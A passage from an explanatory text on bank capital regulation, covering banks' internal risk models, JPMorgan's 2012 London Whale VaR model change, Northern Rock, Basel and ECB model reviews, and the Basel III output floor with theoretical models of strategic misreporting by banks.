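A more subtle form of error fits the evidence much better. If several banks compete to lend to a company and each makes an honest estimate of its PD, the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital under IRB, can offer the best terms and is the most likely to win the business. Banks therefore tend to make the loans whose risk they have underestimated, a problem economists call the winner's curse. This would explain why the gap was largest on new loans, why existing customers' PDs did not fall and why lending grew most to companies with low PDs. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but argue, mainly from the interest rates, that the banks also knew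 they were underestimating risk. The interest-rate comparison rests on few observations, so the winner's curse could be a substantial part of the explanation.

The evidence on choice of model is mixed. A bank might have hurried its most optimistic models through approval, but then its existing loans should have shown the problem as clearly as its new ones. It might instead have favoured models that set PDs too low for safe companies and too high for risky ones. Such a model could pass a check of average PDs against average defaults and still save capital, because of the shape of the curve relating PD to capital. This is consistent with the large errors on the safest loans, but it doesn't explain why the German PDs were also too low on average.

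Limited evidence counts against another possible explanation, that the rules made the models too rigid. Banks had to use approved models, and supervisors discouraged frequent manual corrections, whereas banks could change their interest rates freely. If rigidity were the cause, banks should have done better under the advanced approach, which gave them more freedom than the foundation approach. But risk weights were lower and losses higher under the advanced approach. These are simple averages, and there were too few suitable loans for a firm conclusion.

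The strongest finding is that banks estimated lower PDs when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold, and that the effect was greater for banks with less capital to spare. The data cannot reliably show whether banks deliberately understated PDs or chose convenient models or inputs, because the incentive is the same and both leave much the same pattern. The winner's curse may also account for part of the gap.

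When a supervisor corrects probabilities of default (PDs) that were too low, it matters whether the bank underestimated them by mistake or to reduce its capital requirement. Raising PDs to match past defaults would restore the missing capital in either case. A bank that had made a mistake would have no reason to resist, but one that gains from low estimates would have reason to look for another input to adjust. Behn and colleagues doubt that a supervisor-designed model would solve this, because banks could still change which loans they made once they knew how the model treated different loans.

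## JPMorgan's change of risk model in 2012

After JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, investigators read its emails, listened to recorded phone calls and examined the spreadsheets behind one of its risk models, whereas the researchers who studied bank loans had only the numbers. A task force of JPMorgan managers published the bank's account in January 2013, in *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The two reports agree on most of what went wrong with the model, but the Senate's is much more critical of the bank's senior managers.

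### An order to reduce risk-weighted assets

JPMorgan took in more deposits than it lent, and its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the surplus, about $350 billion. A small team in London ran the CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives originally meant to make money when companies got into trouble and the bank's other assets lost value. Many of the contracts were on indices that combine credit default swaps on a hundred or more companies. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale.

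In December 2011 JPMorgan told its Chief Investment Office (CIO) to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets (RWA), as part of a wider effort to lower the bank's capital requirement before stricter rules on trading positions took effect. The traders estimated that closing positions could cost about $500 million, so they added offsetting positions instead. The portfolio already stood to gain if risky companies weakened, so they sold credit protection on safer companies, a position that would gain if credit conditions improved.

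A model built on the assumption that the two sides move together will show less risk after such a trade, even though the portfolio is larger. If the two sides stop moving together, the bank can lose on both. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, according to the Senate subcommittee.

### From breach to new model

JPMorgan set limits on the value at risk (VaR) of each business and of the whole bank. It used one-day VaR at 95% confidence, a looser standard than the 99% in the capital rules. The Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its $95 million limit in mid-January 2012. By 19 January the whole bank had been over its own $125 million limit for four days in a row, mainly because of the CIO.

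The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Risk staff had told them that the CIO would soon have an improved model, which they expected to cut its VaR by 44%. JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month, about two weeks after the first breach.

| VaR of the Chief Investment Office | Old model | New model |
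|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average for the first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The CIO was back within its limit without having sold anything. The portfolio then lost $69 million in February and $550 million in March, by the traders' own valuations. On 13 April JPMorgan reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, and did not mention that the model had changed. Investors could compare this with $69 million for the previous quarter and conclude that the CIO's risk was steady, although under the old model it had almost doubled.

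On 10 May JPMorgan announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. The loss later grew to nearly $6 billion, according to an SEC order, and to at least $6.2 billion by the Senate's count. The bank also went back to its old model on 10 May. Dimon told investors that the new model had proved inadequate, but he presented the change as routine. "There are constant changes and updates to models," he said, in remarks reported by Institutional Investor. By April 2013 the bank had replaced the old model again and was using at least its fourth model for these derivatives since January 2012, according to a press report reposted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

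### A sum in place of an average

The task force found that the new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, with data copied and pasted between them. Staff often changed formulas and code and had few controls to catch mistakes. According to the trade magazine Financial Advisor, the task force also found that the London specialist who built the model had never created or implemented one of this kind, and that the bank had given him too little support.

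One error was in how the spreadsheet measured changes in the default rates implied by market prices. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. For example, if a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result was 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1), but the spreadsheet recorded 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2).

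VaR also fell by about half, but some of that fall may have come from legitimate changes in method rather than the error. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR, but it could not tell by how much, when the error had entered the spreadsheet, or whether it affected every instrument.

The Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, noticed the spreadsheets. The finance magazine CFO reports that the group called the process "error prone". It approved the model anyway, after limited backtesting, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the calculations. The CIO never did, and nobody checked whether it had once the model was in use.

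The CIO's own risk managers were in a poor position to object. Their risk committee seldom met, and some did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions that caused the losses.

### What the regulator heard

The OCC, one of the US bank regulators, supervised the JPMorgan bank whose deposits the CIO invested. In January, the bank told the OCC in routine reports that the CIO had exceeded its VaR limit and that a new model would sharply lower its VaR. The Senate subcommittee found that examiners asked about neither. They also failed to notice for weeks that some regular reports on the CIO had stopped arriving. When press coverage in April prompted them to ask about the portfolio, the bank assured them that it was a hedge.

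The subcommittee accused JPMorgan of withholding information and the OCC of missing what it had been told. The model change was mainly an example of the OCC's failure, since a supervisor who hears that a new model will cut reported risk by nearly half has good reason to ask how.

JPMorgan used the halved figure for limits and public reports, so the change did not directly halve the capital it had to hold. The bank later raised its risk-weighted assets for March 2012, after regulators gave guidance on several market-risk models, including some it had used for this portfolio.

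### "Optimising" capital

The Senate report also covers staff discussions about the models that did set capital. Under the new trading rules, different groups of credit positions fell under different measures. Early in 2012 Patrick Hagan, who had built the VaR model, sent an email about "optimizing" regulatory capital. He suggested that the CIO divide its positions between two groups in whatever way produced the lowest total. He described this as a search for the best result from "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula" and did not think of it as regulatory arbitrage.

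It was still arbitrage, since moving a position between groups does not change its risk. Hagan could fairly reply that if the rules let a bank choose, it has to choose something, and no bank will pick the expensive option. His email shows how openly staff looked for a lower number, but it is not evidence that he put the error into the VaR spreadsheet on purpose.

The comprehensive risk measure, one of the capital measures in the new rules, estimates how much a portfolio of credit derivatives could lose in a very bad year. At the start of March, the estimate for the CIO's portfolio was $6.3 billion, about twice the January result. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager at the CIO, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The portfolio went on to lose almost exactly that much, though the close match is partly luck, since the measure estimates losses in an extreme year and does not forecast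 actual losses.

### Error, weak review or pressure

JPMorgan mainly blamed error and poor management in the CIO. Its slides for investors, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. The task force said that work on the new model had begun in 2011, months before the breaches, because CIO staff thought the old one overstated risk. If so, nobody invented the model in January to get around the limit.

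But the task force also found some evidence that the Model Review Group had rushed its review because the CIO was pressing for approval, and that the rush may have made the group more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The Senate subcommittee went further and described the model change as one of several ways the CIO had disregarded its risk limits, along with raising them and ignoring them. It counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012.

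Neither source is neutral. The task force consisted of managers who worked for Dimon, and Gandel (2013) noted in *JPMorgan's London Whale review* that the task force's views of the chief executive matched the conclusions he had already reached about himself, though JPMorgan's board halved his pay for 2012. The subcommittee was building a case for tighter regulation. Their disagreement matters less for the account of the model itself, because the most damaging details, including the division error and the hurried review, come from the bank.

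Those details fit an ordinary error that survived because its result was welcome. A mistake that doubled VaR would have pushed the CIO further over its limit, and the traders would have looked for it within days, but one that halved VaR solved their problem. The outcome could therefore favor low numbers without anyone falsifying anything. Weiland immediately doubted a high number, while a low one passed review despite known defects.

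The new model did not cause the $6.2 billion loss on its own. Even the old one put VaR at only about $130 million, and a one-day figure does not indicate how much a bank can lose over several months in positions too large to sell. But if the old model had stayed in place, the CIO would have remained over its limit. Dimon would have had to make it cut the portfolio or approve a much higher limit, and either would have drawn attention to the trades in February rather than April.

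### Whether banks usually report too little trading risk

The first studies of other banks found that losses exceeded reported VaR less often than the models allowed, the opposite of what would be expected if those banks behaved like the CIO. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien examined daily trading results and 99% VaR figures from six large US banks between January 1998 and March 2000. The banks' VaR was generally too high. A simple statistical forecast based only on each bank's past profits and losses would have allowed lower figures and followed changes in volatility better. The losses that did exceed VaR were sometimes much larger than it and tended to cluster, as in the market turmoil of autumn 1998.

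Canadian banks were even more cautious. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang studied 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks. An accurate 99% model would have produced about 74 backtesting exceptions, but there were only two. The researchers suggested that the banks were extremely careful and gave too little credit for diversification when they combined the VaR of different desks. Trading results can also include fees and other steady income, which makes exceptions rarer without improving the model.

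In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found substantially more exceptions to the same kind of figures in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading operations. Plosser and Santos found a similar link between banks' capital and their estimates for loans.

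Turbulent markets can reduce a bank's equity and also produce exceptions, even when the bank is not under-reporting, because a model based on calmer prices takes time to catch up. To rule out this explanation, Begley and his co-authors used a feature of the Basel rules that makes the expected benefit of under-reporting change abruptly. For example, the multiplier can jump at the fifth exception in a year. There is no reason to expect market turbulence to follow such a step in the rules, so a change in reporting around it suggests that banks wanted to save capital.

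The findings are compatible if banks report cautiously when they have plenty of equity but not when they are short of it. Take a bank whose true VaR of $30 million means a capital charge of $90 million. Reporting $36 million raises the charge by $18 million but makes awkward questions about exceptions less likely. A bank with plenty of equity may accept that. A bank short of equity may be tempted to under-report instead, because the penalties are mild. If it reported $15 million, the charge would fall to $45 million at first. Even at the top multiplier of 4, it would be $60 million, a third less than the accurate figure requires. The real deterrent is that a supervisor could withdraw approval of the model, which would produce about 30 exceptions a year if results were normally distributed.

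The early samples also ended before the financial crisis, at a time when few large banks were desperate for capital. All these studies count exceptions for a whole bank, so the cautious figures of other desks can hide one desk's understated risk. Exception counts are also reliable only if positions are valued honestly. In July 2012 JPMorgan cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted the values that the CIO's traders had put on their positions. Backtesting against the original values would have made the new model look better than it was.

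## How supervisors approved, compared and corrected banks' models

How safe it was to let banks use their own models depended on how well supervisors checked the models. In 2013 the Basel Committee published tests in which banks assessed identical portfolios. From 2017 to 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 inspections of models at 65 banks, and most of the decisions that followed restricted how a bank could use its model. In Britain, an approval in 2007 had drawn attention because the bank that received it suffered a run less than three months later.

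### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on wholesale funding, money borrowed from financial markets rather than from savers. In June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank regulator, approved the lender's models for use under Basel II.

Approval could free a lot of capital at a mortgage bank. Under Basel I's 50% weight, £100 of mortgages needed £4 of capital. If a bank's model produced a weight of, say, 20%, the same mortgages needed £1.60. The bank could use the other £2.40 to support new lending or return it to shareholders. Northern Rock announced a higher interim dividend because it expected to release capital. The dividend was about £60 million, 30% more than the year before, according to Property Week.

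In August the markets that Northern Rock borrowed from seized up, as they did for the conduits. On Friday 14 September, with the Bank of England providing emergency support, customers queued outside Northern Rock's branches to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times.

The FSA's approval of Northern Rock's models did not cause the run on the bank. The £60 million dividend was not due until 26 October, so the bank still had the money when the queues formed. Northern Rock needed to replace borrowing that was falling due, whereas the approved models measured a different risk, that its borrowers would not repay their loans. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, held the directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties because they had relied too heavily on wholesale funding. The FSA also put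 the blame first on the board, for failing to create a durable way of funding the bank. More capital might have reassured some lenders, but it would not have reopened the funding markets.

Both bodies also criticised the FSA's supervision. The regulator admitted that it had not been intense or rigorous enough to challenge Northern Rock's board on its business model. Its internal auditors found that three heads of department had been responsible for the bank in the period they reviewed, and that none had met its senior managers, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The division in charge, which should have been questioning how Northern Rock funded itself, had been busy with several large takeovers and with preparing for Basel II. The audit also found that too few people were directly supervising the bank, The Independent reported.

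The FSA let Northern Rock plan on holding less capital although, by the regulator's own account, it had not properly examined the bank's main weakness. None of this shows whether the bank's models were accurate.

### Giving every bank the same borrowers

A supervisor who examines one bank's model has little to compare it with, because every bank holds different assets. In a hypothetical-portfolio test, every bank assesses the same borrowers or trading positions, so any difference in their results must come from the models or the rules.

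The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the test for lending. Thirty-two large banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. For each borrower to which it had real exposure, a bank reported its estimate of the probability of default (PD) and, if it used the advanced approach, of the loss given default (LGD). The Committee excluded other borrowers so that banks would report estimates they actually used. It then worked out the risk weight that each answer implied and compared that weight with the median for the borrower.

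To show how the differences affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10% and recalculated it with the median risk weights. For example, a bank might have 10 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets (RWA), of which 40 come from loans to governments, banks and companies. If its risk weights on these loans average 20% below the median, the loans would produce 50 of RWA at median weights (40 divided by 0.8). Total RWA would rise to 110, and the capital ratio would fall to 9.1%.

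The ratios of 22 of the 32 banks moved by less than one percentage point. Eight banks' ratios rose by more than a point and only two fell by more than a point, so the outliers were more often unusually cautious than unusually lenient. The largest rise was from 10% to 11.8%, and the largest fall was from 10% to 7.8%.

Banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky each borrower was. They disagreed most about loss given default (LGD). For many governments, the middle half of the banks' LGD estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. A bank that expects to lose 50% of a loan if the borrower defaults needs two and a half times as much capital as one that expects to lose 20% on the same loan. Some banks also tended to assign lower probabilities of default to borrowers from their own region.

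Committee staff visited 12 of the banks. Several outliers explained that they had applied data on medium-sized companies to large, highly rated ones. Others explained that they had so few defaults in their data that they adjusted their LGDs largely by expert judgement. The Committee cautioned that an outlier is not necessarily wrong.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes a similar test of trading models, in which 15 banks measured the risk of the same set of mostly simple positions. For lending, the Committee analysed supervisory data on about 100 banks' actual portfolios to estimate how much of the variation reflected real differences in risk.

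| | Lending | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in the test | Ratios of 7.8% to 11.8% at common risk weights, from a reported 10% | A "substantial" gap between the lowest and highest results |
| Real differences in risk | Up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights on actual portfolios | None in the test; impossible to judge from banks' public reports |
| National rules and supervisors' decisions | Capital floors 3% and partial use of the standardised approach 5% of the variation in total RWA | A sizeable part; supervisors' multipliers alone about a quarter |
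| Banks' modelling choices | Part of the rest, with no separate figure | Most of the rest, from a few key choices |

The estimate of three quarters is an upper limit, and the Basel Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the true level of risk. Not all the remaining variation is a fault, because proper supervision may add to it. When a supervisor distrusts a bank's trading model and raises its multiplier, the bank's requirement moves away from those of its peers. A second trading exercise later in 2013 broadly confirmed the first, and the Committee found that results usually varied more for complex positions.

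Most of the banks' ratios were close, so Business Standard's opinion column *Model behaviour* was too harsh on those banks when it called the lending results "another blow to the self-assessment of banking risk". But an investor comparing two banks that both reported 10% could not have known that one would have 7.8% and the other 11.8% on a common measure.

A more serious weakness is that the test compares banks' PDs with one another and not with later defaults. If every bank halved its PDs, the median would halve too and no bank would stand out. In the German loan data, average PDs under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) were about a third below actual default rates, and a test against the median would have missed whatever part of that error the banks shared. Supervisors can use the test to decide which models to inspect, but a bank in the middle of the range may still need inspecting.

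EU supervisors have since made this comparison annual, through exercises run by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks. In the 2023/24 test of trading models, which covered 43 banks from 13 countries, most banks' results were fairly close together, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025). The EBA published the latest report in the series, *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), in June 2026.

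### The ECB's inspections

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. National supervisors had approved these banks' models under different interpretations of the same rules. At the start of 2016, the ECB launched a review to check whether the models complied with the law and gave comparable results. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports the outcome of the review, which covered 65 banks, including nearly all those under the ECB's direct supervision that used internal models.

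Inspectors examined almost all of these banks' trading models and the credit models that covered 66% of the relevant lending. They made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB chose credit models that were large or raised concerns, so the results may look worse than those from a random sample.

| Type of model | Inspections | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
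| Credit: households and smaller companies | 85 | 67% on PD; 95% on LGD, where inspectors reviewed it |
| Credit: large companies, banks and specialised lending | 76 | 96% on PD or LGD |
| Trading | 31 | About 60% on value at risk (VaR) methods |
| Counterparties in derivatives trades | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

Some findings reflected unclear rules or looser national interpretations, and many concerned poor documentation. Others directly affected capital, and the ECB gives two hypothetical examples of how.

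In the first example, a bank's customers grow from 500 to 2,400 over seven years, while the share that default each year falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided all defaults by all customers, which gives 2.7% (280 divided by 10,300). That method gives more weight to years with more customers, which are the good years for a bank that grew during a boom. Banks could easily make this mistake without intending to lower their estimates, and it would have raised the estimated probability of default for a bank that grew during a recession.

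The second example is about which years of data a bank includes. The law required at least five. In the ECB's example, the average default rate is 1.6% over the years 2005 to 2017, but 0.8% over the last five years because they leave out the financial crisis. For a 2.5-year company loan with an LGD of 45%, the lower PD would cut the capital requirement by about a fifth. Because a bank could meet the five-year minimum and still halve its PD, the ECB asked banks to show that their period included enough bad years.

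The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, some still unissued when it published the report in April 2021. Most deadlines for repairs were at least a year away, so where a model understated the capital requirement, the ECB immediately limited the model's use until the bank fixed the problem. It included at least one such limit in 74% of the decisions. For example, where inspectors doubted a bank's LGDs in general, the ECB often required the bank to use at least the regulator's standard values. In a few cases, where it doubted both PDs and LGDs, it required RWA to be at least as high as under the standardised approach.

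For trading models, the ECB changed the multiplier applied to VaR according to the number and severity of unresolved findings. The average addition across the 30 banks was 0.63, so a bank with a steady VaR of €30 million would need €109 million of capital instead of €90 million. The multiplier rose at half of the banks and fell at eight, which suggests the ECB was not simply looking for reasons to raise requirements.

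The ECB expected the review to raise RWA on the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, that requires €22 billion of extra capital. The banks' ratios of common equity, the highest-quality capital, would fall by 0.71 percentage points on average and by 0.51 at the median bank. In its press release, the ECB (2021) said the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated", which is slightly too simple for two reasons. The 12% also includes model changes that the ECB approved during the review, and 81 of the 200 inspections were combined with a bank's own request for approval. The inspectors also tested mainly whether models followed the rules, rather than how well they predicted losses.

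### The case for stronger supervision

The ECB concluded that banks could keep their models. It argued that supervisors could oversee models consistently across a large area, and that the models' reliability should not be in doubt once banks had fixed the faults. On this view, internal models go wrong when supervisors have too few staff or too little power, and the remedy is to give them more of both.

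The review supports much of this argument. Inspectors found errors that a comparison between banks would probably have missed, such as a default rate calculated with the wrong denominator. They could see the data and code, and all teams used the same methods. The ECB could also impose binding limits immediately, whereas the SEC had struggled to press investment banks that were free to leave its programme. A standardised approach would have avoided the modelling errors, but it would also have discarded whatever the banks' data correctly showed about their borrowers.

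Such supervision takes a lot of work. An average inspection lasted about 30 weeks, including 14 at the bank, and the ECB called the review an unprecedented investment of time and resources. Even before the review began, supervisors had too few inspectors to handle banks' routine requests for approval of new or changed models. They completed it by moving staff from other inspections and relying heavily on consultants, whose contracts had to bar them for a time from related work for other clients. Requests then increased because banks needed approval for the fixes to their models. The ECB planned to add staff, use lighter checks for less important models and limit the number of inspections.

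Critics can argue that the corrections came very late. Banks could get their supervisors' approval to set capital with their own models from 2007, but the inspections began only in 2017. A faulty model approved at the start could therefore have kept a bank's requirement too low for ten years, including the financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The bank would have kept the benefit, because the ECB's decisions raised future requirements but did not recover dividends already paid. However, the ECB took over supervision of these banks only in 2014, and some practices became clear breaches only after it had set out how it read the rules.

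With more staff, supervisors would have made many of the corrections sooner. Extra staff would have helped less with loans to large companies and banks, where almost every inspection produced a severe finding. Few such borrowers default, so an inspector has hardly more evidence than the bank about the right loss given default (LGD). For these loans, the ECB often fell back on the regulator's own number. It also found that banks' LGDs for them became more alike after the review, but this was partly because a common minimum raises the lowest estimates even if no one has learned more about the risk. The Basel Committee had already decided in 2017 to stop banks using their own LGDs for some of these loans, and to set a floor on the total capital requirement that models could produce.

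## Basel III's output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far banks' own models could reduce their capital requirements. Under its output floor, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with internal models may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised approach. Economists disagree about whether the floor makes banks report risk more honestly or mainly makes safe lending more expensive. The EU began phasing it in in 2025. In March 2026 US regulators proposed to end internal models for loans but keep them for trading, with no output floor.

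### How the floor works

Suppose a bank's internal models give risk-weighted assets of 60, while the standardised approach gives 100. The floor is 72.5% of the standardised figure, so the bank must use 72.5 instead of 60. If it has 9 of capital, its capital ratio falls from 15% (9 divided by 60) to 12.4% (9 divided by 72.5), although neither its capital nor its assets have changed. To report 15% again, it would need about 10.9 of capital. If its models had given 80, which is above the floor, the floor would have made no difference.

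The Basel Committee (2017) applied the floor to a bank's total RWA, so a bank can offset a very low figure in one business with a higher one elsewhere. Suppose the modelled total of 60 consists of 10 for mortgages and 50 for everything else, and the standardised figures are 40 and 60. If the models gave 65 instead of 50 for everything else, the total would be 75 and the bank would clear the floor, even though its mortgage figure would still be a quarter of the standardised one.

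Banks must also publish their standardised RWA, which lets investors see how much capital the models save. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that the floor in effect caps that saving at 27.5%.

### Limits on what banks may estimate

The 2017 agreement also restricted the models themselves. It barred banks from using their own models for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, failed systems or lawsuits. Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements* lists what a bank may still estimate for lending.

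| Type of asset | What the bank may estimate |
|---|---|
| Loans to banks and other financial institutions | Probability of default (PD) only |
| Loans to companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million | PD only |
| Loans to smaller companies | All inputs, subject to minimum values |
| Loans to households | All inputs, subject to minimum values |
| Loans to governments | As before |
| Shares | Nothing: standardised approach only |

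The first two rows cover borrowers that rarely default, so banks have little data on losses.

The minimum values, or input floors, stop a bank from assuming that a loan is almost free of risk. The lowest PD for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. On a 2.5-year loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, this raises the lowest possible risk weight from about 14% to about 20%. A bank that uses its own LGD estimate for an unsecured loan to a smaller company must set it at no less than 25%. If the bank had estimated 10%, the floor multiplies the capital requirement by two and a half.

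Input floors correct extremely low estimates but not moderately low ones. The German loans that looked safest had an average PD of 0.06%, about a ninth of their actual default rate, and a minimum of 0.05% would have barely narrowed that gap.

### The leverage ratio as a second backstop

The output floor works only if the standardised weights are roughly right. Before 2007, those weights required just $16 million of capital for $1 billion of AAA mortgage CDOs, so a floor at 72.5% of that would have been $11.6 million.

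Basel III therefore also set a minimum leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total exposure, whatever the assets. On $1 billion of AAA securities, that is $30 million of capital. The largest international banks need more, because the Committee added a leverage buffer equal to half of each bank's risk-based buffer for systemic importance. A bank with a risk-based buffer of 2% therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4%. If the bank in the first example has total exposure of 200, its 9 of capital gives it a ratio of 4.5%, which is enough. With exposure of 250, its ratio would be 3.6%, which would meet the general 3% minimum but not the 4% requirement.

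An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, claims that bank lobbyists hate the leverage ratio because it is harder to game than a rule based on risk weights. But a bank short of capital under the leverage ratio has reason to game it by selling government bonds and lending to failing companies, since it needs the same 3% capital for both. Risk weights discourage this, which is why the Committee kept both requirements.

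### Why supervisors may not get honest reports

A bank that understates its risk can hold less capital right away, and it faces a penalty only if someone catches it while it can still be punished. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, showed that supervisors with limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks may need a leverage ratio to get truthful reports. He argued that shareholders with more of their own money at stake gain less from risks whose worst losses would fall on others, and that a bank with more capital has more left after a loss, so a penalty can still hurt it.

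For example, if a bank with 2 units of capital loses 5, its shareholders lose 2, others bear the remaining 3, and the supervisor has nothing left to fine. If the bank had started with 6, its shareholders would have borne the whole loss and the supervisor could still fine it the remaining 1.

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, reached a much less favourable view of leverage ratios and floors. His model has four steps:

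1. The regulator publishes a formula that turns each possible risk model into a capital requirement. It may also announce penalties that depend on the bank's later losses.
2. The bank learns which risk model is correct, but the regulator does not. The bank can report that model or a more optimistic one. Lying has a cost, such as the time it takes to convince the supervisor.
3. The bank lends as much as its requirement allows. Its equity is fixed, so with 5 of equity it can lend 62.5 under an 8% requirement and 100 under a 5% requirement.
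4. Some borrowers default, and the regulator collects any penalties.

Deposit insurance makes the bank want to lend more than is good for society, and an optimistic risk model lets it. It will report honestly only if lying costs more than the extra lending earns.

Penalties for high losses can give a risky bank a reason to report its risk honestly. Suppose a safe bank has a 90% chance of low losses and a risky bank has a 50% chance. If they gave up using internal models, the safe bank would earn 1.8 and the risky bank 1.5. The regulator lets any bank that reports low risk keep 2.0 after low losses and nothing after high losses. A bank that reports high risk keeps 1.5 in either case. The safe bank then expects 1.8 (90% of 2.0) from an honest report. The risky bank expects 1.5 from an honest report and only 1.0 (50% of 2.0) from lying, so it tells the truth.

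The scheme weakens when the two kinds of bank are hard to tell apart. If the risky bank had an 85% chance of low losses, it would expect 1.7 from lying, and these penalties would deter it only if lying also cost it at least 0.2.

Penalties may not work at all when models differ only in their estimates of extreme losses. Banks have plenty of data on ordinary losses, so plausible models tend to give similar estimates of those. The first evidence that a model was too optimistic may be a loss that bankrupts the bank, leaving it unable to pay a penalty. Colliard's example is Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that reported good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation.

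He considers three ways around this problem. The government could rescue failed banks that had reported high risk and let the others fail, but this would give public money to the shareholders of some failed banks. It could require so much capital that even an optimistic bank would survive to pay its penalty, but safe banks would then lend too little. Or it could reward banks for reporting high risk, which could be very expensive.

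Penalties for understating risk are even harder to apply to loans. An earlier draft, *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), notes that the credit-risk formula is meant to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000. If a regulator only counted the years in which losses exceeded that level, a bank could understate its risk tenfold and go unnoticed for a hundred years on average.

A bank can lower its capital requirement without falsifying anything, by choosing a more optimistic model. Colliard cites a comparison by the economist Nikola Tarashev, who applied several academic credit models to the same BBB-rated bonds. The most pessimistic model gave a capital requirement of 2.8%, and the most optimistic gave 2.3%, which is 18% lower.

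### How a floor could make matters worse

If the regulator cannot use penalties, the best solution in Colliard's model is a flatter formula, in which each bank's requirement depends less on what it reports. Suppose the ideal requirements for a safe, a middling and a risky bank are 4%, 6% and 8%. The regulator might set them at 5%, 6% and 7% instead. The safe bank then holds more capital than it should and the risky bank holds less, but banks gain less by misreporting their risk.

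A floor of 5% would produce requirements of 5%, 6% and 8%. This raises only the lowest requirement, so the risky bank can still cut its own from 8% to 6% by claiming to be medium-risk. In the model, the safest banks report honestly under a floor but hold too much capital. Somewhat riskier banks, which would otherwise have claimed to be very safe, have no reason to report risk low enough to put them below the floor. The riskiest banks behave as they would without a floor.

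With a single bank, the output floor always reduces misreporting, although the harm from lost lending may outweigh the benefit of more honest reports. With many banks, the floor can increase misreporting. The safest banks have to lend less, so loans become scarcer and interest rates rise. Riskier banks that are still above the floor then gain more from each extra loan, so they report more optimistic models in order to lend more. These banks take on more debt, while the safe banks become safer.

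Colliard therefore ranks penalties first, a flatter formula second, and floors and leverage ratios last. He differs from Blum partly because Blum's model has only two types of bank, and a flatter formula is no longer equivalent to a floor when there are more than two.

This is a good reason not to expect a floor to solve dishonest reporting, but it does not show that a floor does harm in practice. Interest rates rise in the model because banks at the floor have fixed equity and so cut lending. The effect would be weaker if they sold new shares or paid smaller dividends instead. Colliard chose the numbers in his simulations for illustration, so they do not show how large the effect would be.

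He also suggests a test of the theory. When a new floor takes effect, banks above it should become more optimistic if they choose models strategically, but not if their mistakes are honest. The studies he cites support the general idea that incentives affect models, but they are not evidence about floors. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, for instance, found that banks adopting internal models were more likely to improve their capital ratios where supervision was weak.

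The journal version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* gives more weight to audits. A supervisor can discourage biased models by auditing them, and a flatter capital formula reduces the cost of auditing because banks have less to gain from cheating.

### When closer inspection backfires

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) argues that audits can also have a hidden drawback. In its example, a bank that owes $1 can invest $1 in a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely situations, and the regulator wants the bank to invest only when the project is profitable overall.

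| Situation | Chance of success | Expected profit overall | Expected gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| B | 40% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| D | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

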